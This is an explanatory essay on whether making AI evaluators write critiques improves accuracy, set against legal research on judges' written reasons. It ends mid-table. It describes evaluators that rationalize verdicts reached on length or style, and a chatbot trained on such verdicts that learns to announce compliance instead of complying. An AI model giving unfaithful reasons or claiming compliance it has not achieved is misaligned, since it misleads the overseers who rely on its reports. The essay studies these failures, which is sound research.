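# Does requiring written reasons make AI evaluators more accurate or only more persuasive?

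## What AI evaluators do and what a written-reasons requirement changes

An AI evaluator is a model that rates or compares the outputs of AI systems. Developers use evaluators to rank chatbots, to choose training data, and to produce the score that another model learns to raise during training. The evaluator may be a general language model prompted to do the job (an LLM judge) or a model trained to score answers (a reward model). Some evaluators return only a number. Many others must write a critique of the answers' strengths and faults before giving a verdict (a score or a preference). Courts and government agencies have a similar duty to give reasons for their decisions.

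Models score other models largely because older automatic metrics and human ratings both have shortcomings. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that a text shares with a reference text. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs-as-Judges* that such metrics often miss fluency, logical coherence and creativity, while human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) also argue in *JudgeBench* that crowdworkers under time pressure cannot reliably check difficult code or intricate proofs, and may favour longer or more plausible-sounding answers.

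On a chatbot benchmark such as ArenaHard, an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 500 prompts with those of a baseline model, and the share of wins becomes the model's result. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists other uses for evaluators' scores: filtering data, picking the best of several candidate answers (best-of-N sampling), and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the last of these, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and an optimizer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. A scoring error on a benchmark misranks a model, but the same error in training does more damage because the optimizer pushes the chatbot towards answers the evaluator overrates.

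### The two designs

A scalar reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y). Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the usual way to build one. People see a prompt with two answers and choose the better one. Engineers take a language model, replace the layers that output words with a layer that outputs a single number, and train it until the chosen answers tend to get the higher number. A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the numbers to the choices:

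P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

The odds depend only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give even odds, and a gap of 1 gives odds of about 73 to 27.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) shows how a reward model, which outputs only a score, rated three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which presents the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered its score only to 4.47. A longer version of the false sentence scored highest, at 4.66. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its length, but they had to infer that by comparing the answers because the scores came without reasons.

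A generative reward model writes a critique of an answer before scoring it. Given a prompt x and an answer y, it samples a critique c from a distribution p(c | x, y), the way a chatbot produces any other text. It then produces a score s from p(s | x, y, c), which includes the critique as input. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul et al., 2024) keeps a separate component that turns the prompt, answer and critique into a number. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini et al., 2024) instead ends the critique by asking whether the answer is correct, and uses the probability of the word "Yes" as the score.

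One of Zhang and colleagues' examples shows the appeal of the second design. A man cancels a $60 cable package and replaces it with Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, at a 20 percent discount. The solution under review treated $10 as the combined price of Hulu and Disney Plus, so it counted $8 for the pair instead of $16 and gave a saving of $42 instead of $34. A verifier that outputs only a number scored this solution 0.999 out of 1. The critique-writing verifier recalculated the price of the pair, marked the step as incorrect, and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015 over repeated critiques. A hand-picked case is weak evidence about accuracy in general, but this one shows a mechanism by which critiques can help. Writing a critique lets the model work through intermediate steps, whereas a model that outputs only a number must compute it in a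 single pass.

Written out in full, the probability of a score in the second design is

p(s | x, y) = Σ p(c | x, y) · p(s | x, y, c)

where the sum runs over every critique the model might have written. The critique is thus a random draw, and the same answer can get a different score on another run; Zhang and colleagues dampen this by sampling many critiques and averaging the scores. The formula also leaves open how much the critique matters. The prompt and the answer still stand among the inputs to the second step, so the score may depend heavily on c, slightly, or not at all. A model that gave the same score after every possible critique would satisfy the equation perfectly well.

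An LLM judge can also give a verdict without reasons, which is called direct scoring. Tan and colleagues test one prompt that asks only for the preferred answer, and another that has the model draft its own answer and analyse both candidates before it decides. A scalar reward model and a generative one usually differ in training data and method as well as in whether they write a critique, so a gap in their performance may have several causes. Comparing the same model with and without a critique is a cleaner test, though the longer prompt may bring in other changes, such as the drafted answer in Tan and colleagues' second prompt.

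### Scoring one answer or comparing two

The notation above describes pointwise evaluation, in which the evaluator receives one answer at a time. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, gives "The score of this response is 3 out of 5" as a typical closing line for such a critique. In pairwise evaluation, the evaluator receives answers A and B together, samples a critique from p(c | x, A, B), and ends with a preference for one of them.

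Li, Dong and colleagues consider the pairwise form especially effective when differences are subtle and hard to quantify. However, an LLM judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, yet prefer the second when it sees them side by side. Pairwise preferences can even be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which is impossible with fixed scalar scores because numbers have an order. Pairwise verdicts also shift with the order in which the answers appear, so careful testers run each comparison in both orders.

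### What the benchmarks count as correct

Researchers test an evaluator by running it on answers that already have trusted labels. Its accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match those labels. Most experiments on written critiques report accuracy on one or more of four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Contents | What counts as correct | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (2024) | 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, in chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning | The chosen answer gets the higher score | 50% |
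| RM-Bench (2024) | About 1,300 prompts in chat, safety, maths and code, with right and wrong answers in three styles | The right answer gets the higher score, across nine pairings of styles | 50% |
| JudgeBench (2024) | 350 answer pairs in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding | The evaluator prefers the right answer in both orders, or in one order with a tie in the other | 25%, without ties |
| RewardBench 2 (2025) | 1,865 prompts in six areas, mostly with one right answer among four | The right answer comes out on top | 25% |

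RewardBench draws on existing test sets. A coding item pairs a correct program with a buggy one, and a safety item may pair a refusal with a dangerous reply. Liu and colleagues objected that many benchmark pairs set a strong model's answer against a weak model's, so an evaluator could score well by recognising the strong model's style. For RM-Bench, they had one model, GPT-4o, write most of the right and wrong answers, and produced each in a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting. In the "hard" pairs, the wrong answer has the more attractive style. A leading reward model of 2024 got 46.6 percent of these right, worse than guessing.

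Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench on a similar idea. They sampled several answers from GPT-4o to difficult questions with known solutions, and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. The swapped-order rule makes the scores look low. An evaluator that guesses at random each time gets 25 percent, and one that always prefers the first answer gets zero. A JudgeBench score of 45 percent is therefore well above chance, although it would be a poor score on RewardBench.

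RewardBench 2 uses new prompts, mostly from real conversations, and models that led on the original RewardBench scored about 20 points lower on it. Some of its questions have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". An evaluator should rank every right answer to these questions above every wrong one, without strong preferences among the right ones.

Other test sets take their labels from human preference, so accuracy means agreement with particular people, and an evaluator can score low without having overlooked anything. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 LLM judges compare about 50,000 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9 percent of the attribute comparisons (leaving out two models with a severe order bias). They differed in how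 much weight they gave each attribute. A critique can therefore describe both answers accurately without settling which is better.

On all four benchmarks in the table, only the verdict earns marks. An evaluator may write anything at all before it.

### Four separate questions

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what that leaves out. A user asks for advertisements for a product called Tips, on the theme of playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a limit of 100 characters. Answer A offers four slogans with hashtags. Answer B offers three labelled options with emojis and a heading stating that they are under 100 characters.

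A human expert preferred B because A never mentions the name Tips, uses hashtags that do not suit an advertisement, and breaks the length limit. A's first slogan is 119 characters long with the hashtags and 95 without them. The expert also criticized B for dropping the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3-mini also preferred B, so its verdict was correct. Its critique praised B for the heading that mentioned 100 characters, the emojis and the clear labels, and faulted A for not mentioning a character count. It did not check the length of any slogan or notice the missing product name, and it matched none of the expert's four reasons. The larger model o3 reached the same verdict and matched three. Wang and colleagues use the term rationale consistency for the share of the human experts' specific reasons that the evaluator also gives.

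A benchmark would give both models full marks, and so would most training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *EnGRICH* that the problem is worse for evaluators than for models that solve maths problems, because a wrong derivation seldom reaches the right answer by luck, while a pairwise evaluator has only two verdicts to choose from. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) show formally in *Judging the Justification* that if training rewards only the correct verdict, two evaluators with the same probability of reaching it earn the same reward, however different their reasons. o3-mini's praise would fit B's heading just as well if the slogans under it were 150 characters long, and a chatbot later trained on such verdicts could learn to announce compliance instead of complying.

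People who recommend written reasons often run together four questions that this example pulls apart.

To test whether writing reasons changes the verdict, researchers can run the same evaluator on the same answers with and without a critique, then count the verdicts that differ beyond the ordinary variation between runs. Wang and colleagues report no verdict from o3-mini without its reasons, so we don't know whether writing them changed its verdict in the advertising example.

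Requiring written reasons can change an evaluator's verdicts without making them more accurate overall. If critiques flip ten verdicts in a hundred, five from wrong to right and five from right to wrong, accuracy stays the same. Whether the requirement improves accuracy is the question researchers have studied most, and answering it requires trusted labels. Ankner and colleagues, for example, measured gains of about five percentage points on RewardBench.

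An evaluator's written reasons are faithful if they reveal what caused its verdict, and rationalization if they justify the verdict without having produced it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, suspect a good deal of rationalization, because a model trained only on final verdicts can pick the winner by length or style and then write judgments that support the choice. Bad reasons can still be faithful, since the heading and emojis may have decided o3-mini's verdict, in which case its critique was a poor argument but accurately described the cause. Similarly, o3 may have matched three of the expert's reasons but chosen B on other grounds. Rationale consistency does not measure faithfulness, because it compares the text with what human experts wrote. Testing faithfulness requires an intervention, such as deleting the heading from B and checking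 whether the verdict changes.

Written reasons are persuasive if they make readers more likely to accept the evaluator's verdict, and only an experiment on readers can measure this. The most important result is whether readers accept right verdicts more often and wrong ones less often. A critique that raises acceptance of both by the same amount makes the evaluator more convincing without helping anyone catch its mistakes.

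Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. Writing reasons might make a model more accurate by allowing it more computation, even when the stated reasons did not determine its verdict. It might also persuade readers without changing any verdicts.

Courts and agencies are a useful comparison because they have had to write reasons for much longer than AI evaluators have. Lawyers have long argued over whether this duty constrains decisions or only makes them look better justified, and researchers have tested parts of that argument on judges and other human decision-makers. The comparison is imperfect, since in many appellate courts the judges vote first and one of them drafts the opinion afterwards, while a critique-first evaluator produces its reasons before its verdict. An engineer can also remove the requirement and rerun thousands of cases overnight, which no court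 could do.

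## What lawyers expect written reasons to do

Courts decide most questions without writing anything down. A trial judge rejects an objection by saying "overruled", and juries give verdicts without explaining them. English appeal judges traditionally spoke their judgments from the bench as soon as argument ended. Since courts can decide cases without written reasons, legal writers have had to explain what written reasons add.

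*Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function* (Oldfather, 2008) finds three purposes for judicial opinions in the literature: they discipline the judge's thinking, supply precedents for later cases, and make decisions legitimate to the parties and the public. Opinions also give higher courts something to review. These aims can conflict. An opinion that makes a hard case look easy may reassure the public while hiding how close the judge came to deciding the other way.

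### A reason covers more than one case

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in a 1995 article, "Giving Reasons", that a reason is nearly always broader than the decision it supports. Someone who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he would carry one whenever rain is forecast. Schauer (2009), in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, applies the point to *Brown v. Board of Education*. The US Supreme Court struck down segregated schools in Topeka on the ground that separate schools are inherently unequal, which applied to segregated schools everywhere. The reason behind a reason is broader still. In *Griswold v. Connecticut*, the Court struck down a ban on contraceptives because such bans restrict privacy, and lawyers could then invoke privacy in cases that had nothing to do with contraception.

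Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise. Other people rely on a court's reason, so the court commits itself to following that reason in later cases within its scope. The commitment is only presumptive, since a later court may find a relevant difference or a stronger opposing reason.

In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court made such a commitment and did not keep it. The Court refused to let state courts enforce private agreements that barred home sales on grounds of race, and the reason it gave was that private discrimination becomes an act of the state whenever the state's courts enforce it. That reason would also cover a racist condition in a will, or a shopkeeper who uses trespass law to remove Black customers. The Court never applied it that broadly, and avoided mentioning *Shelley* in later cases about racially restrictive trusts and sit-in demonstrators. Someone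 who read only the *Shelley* opinion could not have known how little the Court would rely on its reason later.

Commitment also has a drawback, because a court that gives a broad reason binds itself in cases whose facts it cannot foresee. Schauer later argued that judges are badly placed to write broad reasons, since the vivid facts of the dispute in front of them seem more typical than they are. Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006), agrees that judges have this problem but argues that the habit of consulting earlier cases shows them a wider range of situations before they generalise. An AI evaluator that sees one pair of answers at a time can make the same error, and it has no earlier cases to consult.

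### Opinions that "won't write"

Patricia Wald, who was a judge on the federal appeals court in Washington, describes how writing an opinion tests a decision in *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric* (Wald, 1995). Even when judges agree on a result after reading the briefs and hearing argument, she says, the true test comes when one of them has to reason it out on paper. The author sometimes finds that the opinion "just won't write", and changes the rationale or even the result. Richard Posner, another appeals judge, offers an explanation in a passage that Oldfather quotes. Reasoning that seemed sound in the head can look half-baked on the page, where the writer reads it with some detachment and wonders how an audience would react.

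Oldfather draws a more detailed mechanism from the psychology of writing. Inexperienced writers mostly transcribe what they already know, while skilled ones go back and forth between working out how to put a point and asking whether they believe it. For example, a writer may notice that readers will need a definition of a key term, try to write one, find that she has no clear idea what the term means, and have to rethink her argument. On this account the benefit comes from the rethinking, so writers who only transcribe get little of it.

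Wald doubts that every written opinion has this effect. In the year to September 1994, the federal appeals courts issued 7,019 published opinions and 20,114 unpublished ones, which courts could not cite as authority. Judges and their clerks wrote most of the unpublished ones within hours or days. Wald writes that explaining a settled result at that speed invites no self-doubt, whereas the author of a published opinion is careful because she knows others will hold her responsible for its logic and its effect on the law. If Wald is right, requiring people to write reasons achieves much less than also holding them responsible for what they write.

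The evidence that some opinions "won't write" is mostly judges' testimony about their own thinking, which is a weak guide to how often this happens. The legal scholar Earl Maltz, whom Oldfather cites, suspects that judges seldom fail to write an opinion that supports their first impression. Where the legal materials support several results, a competent author can defend any of them, so having to write an opinion rules out very little.

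Writing out reasons may make some decisions worse. Oldfather points to rulings that depend on many small impressions, such as whether a witness is credible. A judge who has to justify such a ruling may give too much weight to whatever is easiest to put into words, and may also become more confident in the ruling. He bases this on laboratory studies of people who explained their choices, and admits that few of those studies involved written explanations. He expects writing to change nothing in easy cases and to help where the decision needs a chain of logical steps.

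### Review and acceptance

More than eight hundred federal judges are supposed to read the same laws in the same way. Wald notes that this won't happen by itself, so higher courts correct lower ones. To do that, they need to know why a judge ruled as she did. In administrative law, courts go further and hold an agency to the grounds it stated when it made its decision.

Readers can't easily tell from a single opinion whether its stated reasons explain the result. Oldfather argues that a series of opinions reveals more. If a court keeps giving the same reasons while its results increasingly depart from them, critics can say that the official rule leaves something out or that the court is being disingenuous.

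Reasons also help people accept decisions. Wald describes explanation as one of the few ways unelected federal judges can justify their power over elected officials. Oldfather adds that litigants care a great deal about whether the process was fair, and that an opinion can show the losing side that the judge heard its arguments by engaging with them.

The goals of acceptance and review conflict, though. A reviewer benefits when the author marks the weakest step in the argument, but an author who wants acceptance has an incentive to play it down. Oldfather concedes that a judge might find it easier to hide an unprincipled decision in a written opinion than in a spoken one, because writing gives her more control over the words.

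### The hunch and the justification

The American legal realists of the 1920s and 1930s doubted that opinions describe how judges decide. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, wrote in 1929 that he studied the material in a case, brooded over it, and waited for a hunch. Jerome Frank, a lawyer who later became a judge, argued in 1930 that judges, like other people, usually start from a conclusion and then look for premises to support it. As Schauer explains the realist view, the rules and precedents in an opinion support the outcome but did not lead the judge to it.

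Schauer points out that saying an opinion "won't write" fits the realists' picture rather well. A judge can discover this only if she already has a result in mind. Wald and the realists can therefore agree that the judge reaches a result first and then looks for support. They differ over how often that search fails and what the judge does when it does.

Wald also describes how a judge's written reasons can differ from her real ones because she needs a colleague's vote, rather than because she decided on a hunch. An appeals panel usually has three members, and an opinion becomes a precedent only if at least two of them agree on its reasoning. The judge writing the opinion therefore picks the rationale that will win a second vote, even if she prefers another. In a close case, a colleague may accept a result he dislikes if the opinion avoids a doctrine he dislikes more.

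In 1961, Richard Wasserstrom replied to the realists that none of this need discredit an opinion. He distinguished how a judge reached a decision (the process of discovery) from whether the law supports it (the process of justification). If a judge saw the answer in a flash while watching a sunset, readers would learn from an honest report of the sunset how she got there, but not whether she was right. Oldfather adds a comparison from Martin Golding, another philosopher of law. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him as he dozed before a fire, and that story has no bearing on whether benzene is a ring. Wasserstrom did allow one connection between the two processes. He thought it makes sense to adopt whichever way of reaching decisions yields the most conclusions that can later be justified.

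Oldfather objects that the reply assumes the law settles which results are justified. When both sides have respectable arguments, something else determines the result, and the opinion may conceal it. A lower-court judge who follows the published reasoning exactly can then be reversed for reasons that nobody wrote down. Oldfather also thinks Wasserstrom and Golding define the decision too narrowly, as the choice of a winner. One defendant may escape liability because he was not negligent, another because the plaintiff was careless too. Both win, but future defendants need to know which ground the court relied on.

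The same division applies to critiques. When the verifier in Zhang and colleagues' example recalculated the price of the streaming services, anyone could check the sum, and the correction would be right whatever had caused the low score. Wasserstrom's reply works well for that critique but badly for one that praises an advertisement's "engaging tone", because a similar phrase could support either candidate. If the advertisement's length decided the verdict, an engineer who relies on the critique to predict the evaluator's next choice will often guess wrong.

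### Must judges believe the reasons they publish?

Schwartzman (2008), in *Judicial Sincerity*, argues that judges should not publish reasons they do not believe. Judgments carry the coercive force of the state, so in his view the people subject to them are owed reasons they can understand and evaluate, and they cannot evaluate grounds that the judge keeps to herself. He lists the grounds on which some scholars would allow insincere reasons, such as protecting the standing of the courts, securing obedience to controversial rulings, and winning colleagues' votes.

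He defines sincerity narrowly. A judge is sincere if she believes what she asserts and means to say it. Candor also requires some disclosure. A judge who believes that either of two reasons would justify the result on its own is not insincere if she publishes only one.

Reasons can be sincere without being faithful. Schwartzman accepts that a person who is mistaken about her own beliefs can still report them sincerely. By the same logic, a judge could fully believe a legal argument that played no part in how she reached her decision.

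Fallon, in *A Theory of Judicial Candor* (2017), distinguishes a minimum duty of candor from an ideal. The minimum requires judges to make only arguments they believe are valid, not to mislead deliberately, and to try to make clear how they could find their reasons adequate. Ideally, they would also disclose the moral and policy views that moved them and look for weaknesses in their own arguments. Fallon once thought that judges who withheld such views failed in their duty, but he now holds that a judge normally breaches no obligation by leaving out even the consideration that decided the case.

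Faithful reasons, in the sense used for AI evaluators, are thus part of Fallon's ideal but not his minimum. Requiring them of an evaluator sets a higher standard than his minimum for judges. The requirement is still reasonable, because the legal minimum depends on what the author believes, and it is unclear whether an evaluator believes anything. An engineer can, however, test whether a stated reason affected the verdict.

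### Predictions for AI evaluators

Each claim lawyers make about written reasons implies something that researchers could observe in an AI evaluator. Most also depend on features of a court that an evaluator may lack.

| Claim about judges | Prediction for an AI evaluator | What the claim relies on |
|---|---|---|
| A reason commits its author | A reason that decides one comparison also decides others where it applies equally, and more reliably than under direct scoring | A record of past reasons, and people who cite it |
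| Some decisions "won't write" | Writing a critique overturns wrong first verdicts more often than right ones | An author who will reconsider, usually with a reputation at stake |
| Writing favours what is easy to put into words | Critiques raise accuracy on step-by-step problems and lower it on matters of overall impression | Only the act of writing |
| Reasons expose errors to review | Reviewers who see the critique catch more wrong verdicts without rejecting more right ones | A competent reviewer who can reverse the verdict |
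| Reasons win acceptance | Readers accept more of the verdicts, possibly including wrong ones | An audience |
| The hunch comes first | The verdict is predictable before the critique begins, and stays the same if someone alters the critique | A result already in mind |

A researcher can test whether giving a reason commits an evaluator to treating like cases alike. Suppose the evaluator marks down an advertisement for exceeding 100 characters. The researcher can show it other pairs in which one advertisement is too long, and count how often that one loses. The advertisements should otherwise be equally good, because other considerations can outweigh a reason, and a better slogan might fairly make up for a few extra characters. The researcher also needs results from direct scoring, where the model gives no written reasons, since it may treat like cases alike without them.

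An evaluator that starts each comparison afresh has no access to its earlier critiques, so it cannot treat them as commitments. Engineers can put past critiques, or a fixed list of criteria, into the prompt. The evaluator would then work more like a court with precedents, and researchers could measure whether the precedents make its verdicts more consistent.

To test the "won't write" claim, a researcher can collect a first verdict by direct scoring, then have the same model write a critique and decide again. The claim holds only if most of the reversed verdicts were wrong. Maltz's doubt suggests a further experiment, in which the researcher tells the evaluator which answer to favour and asks for a critique to match. If the critiques for wrong answers are as convincing as those for right ones, the need to write a plausible critique does very little to screen out wrong verdicts.

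An AI evaluator's lack of reputation is harder to make up for than its lack of memory. In Wald's account, a judge writes an opinion carefully because her reputation with colleagues and later courts depends on it, but an AI evaluator has no career to protect. Training could encourage similar care, but only if it penalised unsound critiques as well as wrong verdicts. Many critiques also go unread, since an evaluator that scores answers for another model's training can produce thousands of them while the optimizer uses only the scores. These critiques most resemble the unpublished opinions Wald describes, which courts produce in bulk almost entirely for the parties and their lawyers.

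## Experiments on reason-giving by judges and in administrative decisions

When a judge says that an opinion "won't write", nobody can check what she would have decided without trying to write it. Experimenters get closer to an answer by giving many judges the same invented case and asking a random subset for written reasons. Because invented cases seldom have an agreed right answer, most researchers measure bias instead. They prepare two versions of a case that differ in one legally irrelevant detail, such as whether the defendant is likeable, and treat a larger difference between the two sets of decisions as a larger bias.

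### The robbery victim who took bribes

In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) used this method on serving Chinese judges and found that dislike of a defendant swayed them significantly less if they wrote reasons before deciding. His doctoral dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016), describes in detail an earlier version of the experiment, in which 145 judges from Zhejiang province took part during training courses.

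The judges read a case in which robbers smash the windows of a woman's car, take a bag containing 80,360 yuan and flee on a motorcycle. She chases them in the car and knocks them down, and one dies. The judges had to decide whether this was lawful self-defence, which means acquittal, or excessive self-defence, which means a manslaughter conviction, and then set a sentence. About half also read that the woman was a government official and that the money was a bribe she had solicited that day. The bribe has no bearing on self-defence, and a separate trial would deal with it.

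Roughly a third of the judges decided immediately, another third wrote reasons first, and the rest had to stay on a page and think for at least a minute before deciding.

| What judges did before deciding | Average sentence, no bribe | Average sentence, bribe | Convicted, no bribe | Convicted, bribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.74 years | 2.04 years | 55.6% | 70.8% |
| Wrote reasons | 0.62 years | 0.96 years | 60.0% | 57.1% |
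| Waited a minute | 0.65 years | 0.98 years | 47.6% | 61.9% |

The bribe added about 1.3 years to the sentence when judges decided directly, and only about a third of a year when they wrote or waited first. These estimates would mean that writing removed three quarters of the bias, but the statistical evidence for that is weak because each figure in the table comes from fewer than 30 judges. The bribe's effect is significant among judges who decided directly and not among those who wrote, but this alone does not show that the two effects differ. Liu estimated the difference between them at 0.96 years with a standard error of 0.53, which is significant only at the 10 percent level. For judges who waited, the difference was 0.97 years with a standard error of 0.59, which is not significant even at that level.

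The pause barely changed the gap in conviction rates, which was 14 points instead of 15, but the gap disappeared among the judges who wrote reasons. None of these differences in convictions is significant, and Liu admits that they are puzzling. The finding that a pause works about as well as writing therefore rests on the sentences the judges gave.

Liu also tested whether writing simply makes judges timid, so that they treat all defendants alike. The same judges received a case about a waiter who stole 23,172 yuan from his co-workers, in which the detail that varied was a recent conviction for theft. Chinese law requires judges to count such a conviction against a defendant. It added 1.05 years to the sentence when judges decided directly and 1.01 years when they wrote first. Writing seems to have reduced the weight judges gave to the bribe but not the weight they gave to the earlier conviction,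 which ought to matter.

The two writing tasks differed, though. In the self-defence case, judges had to explain what could justify an acquittal and what could justify a conviction. In the theft case, they explained only why the sentence they had in mind was appropriate. Arguing both sides may have caused some of the effect that Liu attributes to writing. Most AI evaluators that compare two answers discuss both, but they can do so while arguing for only one.

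In the self-defence case, judges who wrote reasons spent 322 seconds before deciding, those who paused spent 284, and those who decided directly spent 206. Confidence was 64 percent among judges who wrote reasons, 66 percent among those who paused, and 72 percent among those who decided directly. Liu takes the lower confidence as a sign that a judge's first impression had conflicted with her later reasoning. In the theft case, where the extra fact was legally relevant, writing did not lower confidence.

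### Reasons before or after the verdict

In another of Liu's experiments, every judge wrote reasons and only the order changed. The case involved a poor man who hit a pedestrian while taking his wife to hospital by motorcycle to give birth. The pedestrian spent 56 days in hospital and lost more income than the driver could easily afford to pay. Liu reads Chinese law as requiring the driver to pay in full, but sympathy for him could lead judges to award less.

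Of the 44 judges who gave their verdict before their reasons, 14 ordered full compensation, compared with 24 of the 37 who wrote their reasons first (p = 0.003). The average award was about 138,000 yuan in the first group and 183,000 yuan in the second. This evidence is much firmer than that from the bribery case, and it suggests that requiring reasons may have little effect on a decision if judges can write them after deciding.

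The judges who decided first were also more confident (69 percent versus 56 percent). Liu suspects that they convinced themselves of their verdict by defending it. An LLM judge that has to print its score before its explanation is in a similar position, at least in that nothing it writes later can change the score.

Some of the effect may have little to do with giving reasons. Before 40 judges decided a different case, Liu asked them a hard, unrelated question about the definition of a legal term. Of these, 27 chose the outcome he regards as less impulsive, compared with 17 of the 37 judges who did not get the question (p = 0.056). If this borderline result holds, putting judges in a legal frame of mind can shift their decisions even when they write nothing about the case.

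The 2018 article also considers judges who decide a case but leave the opinion to someone else, such as a law clerk. Liu found that delegating the writing strengthened the bias. The same problem could arise when one model scores answers and another writes the critiques. The scoring model would get none of the benefit of writing, but readers would still see a reasoned verdict.

### How judges justify a biased result

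Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, studied what judges write after an improper influence has affected their decisions. The participants were, again, serving Chinese judges. In one case, about a landlord who handed over a property late, judges awarded the tenant more compensation when the case description portrayed the landlord as having poor moral character.

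Judges could reach that result without mentioning the landlord's character in their opinions. Liu and Li found that judges interpreted legal standards and concepts to suit the outcome, and adjusted whether a rule applied at all. The judges also found or denied that one event caused another or that someone could have foreseen it, and drew different conclusions from the same facts. These are all ordinary steps in legal reasoning. A judge who dislikes the landlord might find that he should have foreseen the tenant's losses, a judge with nothing against him might find the opposite, and either opinion could look respectable. The bias becomes visible only when a researcher compares many opinions across versions of the case that differ in the landlord's character.

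*Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022), a survey of experiments on judges, discusses this result alongside Liu's. Engel interprets them as showing that judges can use reasons to rationalize a biased decision they have already made, but that having to spell out the reasons beforehand reduces the bias. This contrast fits the motorcycle case, though it comes from a handful of experiments by overlapping groups of authors, on judges in one country.

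Other experiments confirm that written reasons can omit what influenced the decision. In *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, Katz asked 339 legal practitioners to interpret ambiguous rules. One question was whether leaving containers of drinking water in the open counts as littering. In one version the water was for hikers, and in the other it was for drug smugglers. Sympathy affected decisions in two of four such cases, even when the practitioners' written reasoning did not mention the detail that had changed. Katz also describes a 2016 experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, in which judges decided an appeal based on a real war crimes case. Legally irrelevant facts about the defendant changed the share of convictions upheld by up to 45 percentage points, but the judges' written reasons cited only law and policy.

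Katz thinks the omission suggests that the judges were unaware of the bias. If so, they were sincere in the legal philosophers' sense, but their reasons were not faithful, and asking them to be more honest would have achieved little. In Katz's own experiments, a narrower instruction about how to reason did help. Participants who had to follow the plain meaning of the rule gave less weight to sympathy than those who considered the legislature's intention or good policy.

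### Asking for reasons on both sides

Liu's judges had been instructed to argue for both verdicts. Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, tested that instruction by itself on judges in Sweden, where lay judges sit alongside professionals. They wrote to all 667 professional judges at the municipal courts and got 239 usable replies. Another 372 came from lay judges.

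The questionnaire described an assault trial in which a witness, Tony T, turned out to have served two years in prison for illegal possession of weapons and arms trafficking. The judges rated how much this counted against his credibility on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "strongly". Some first had to write why the conviction would affect his credibility and why it would not.

Among professional judges, 76 percent of those who answered directly and 79 percent of those who gave reasons thought the conviction irrelevant. The two groups differed more at the other end of the scale, where seven of the 143 direct answers called the conviction clearly or strongly damaging and none of the 96 answers with reasons did. Zenker and colleagues calculated an 87 percent probability that giving reasons had lowered the weight professionals put on the conviction, and they call this weak evidence. For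 lay judges the probability was 38 percent, so giving reasons was slightly more likely to have raised the weight than lowered it.

Judges who are willing to write two lists of reasons for a stranger may differ from those who are not. The researchers also discarded replies from people in the reasons group who left the lists blank. If more people drop out of one randomly chosen group than the other, the groups no longer match, and that mismatch could easily produce a difference of three percentage points.

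A deeper problem is that the experiment cannot show whether giving reasons leads judges to underrate a fact that matters. Zenker and colleagues did not decide beforehand how much weight a weapons conviction should get. They assumed that if judges who gave reasons put less weight on it, the others had been biased. Under that assumption, giving reasons can only reveal a bias or have no effect.

### Party loyalty, framing and scale

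American federal agencies have had to explain their regulations since 1946, and for major ones they must also compare costs and benefits numerically. *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?* (Chen and Libgober, 2023) tested simple versions of both duties on ordinary American adults, recruited online to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and region. The samples were far larger than would be possible with judges. In each experiment, some people had to explain their view in a few sentences before choosing a policy, some had to work through a cost-benefit calculation, some did both, and some did neither.

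In one experiment, researchers attributed a highway bill at random to Democrats or Republicans and asked 4,679 people whether they supported it. In another, 1,975 people chose between a safe programme and a gamble in a well-known puzzle about a disease. People gamble more when the puzzle describes the same outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved. In the last experiment, 1,171 people considered a crop insurance scheme that would create either 500 or 2,500 jobs.

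A simple comparison of people who wrote reasons with people who did not would be misleading here. Writing might make everyone more sceptical of the highway bill, whichever party proposed it, and that would not be a reduction in partisanship. Chen and Libgober therefore used a difference-in-differences test:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂R + β₃TR + ε

Y is 1 if a person supports the bill and 0 otherwise. T is 1 if the bill came from the person's own party, and R is 1 if the person had to follow the procedure being tested before choosing. The party label changes support by β₁ without the procedure and by β₁ + β₃ with it, so β₃ is the change in the bias. The coefficient β₂ captures any general effect of the procedure on support, such as added scepticism.

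With no procedure, people were 29.7 points more likely to support the bill when it came from their own party. After a cost-benefit calculation, the gap was 18.8 points, so β₃, the change in the gap, was −10.9. For written reasons, β₃ was practically zero. Each t-value in the table below is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values beyond about ±2 are usually considered statistically significant.

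| Bias | Effect without a procedure | Change with written reasons | Change with a cost-benefit calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party label | 29.7 points | none (t = −0.01) | −10.9 (t = −3.90) |
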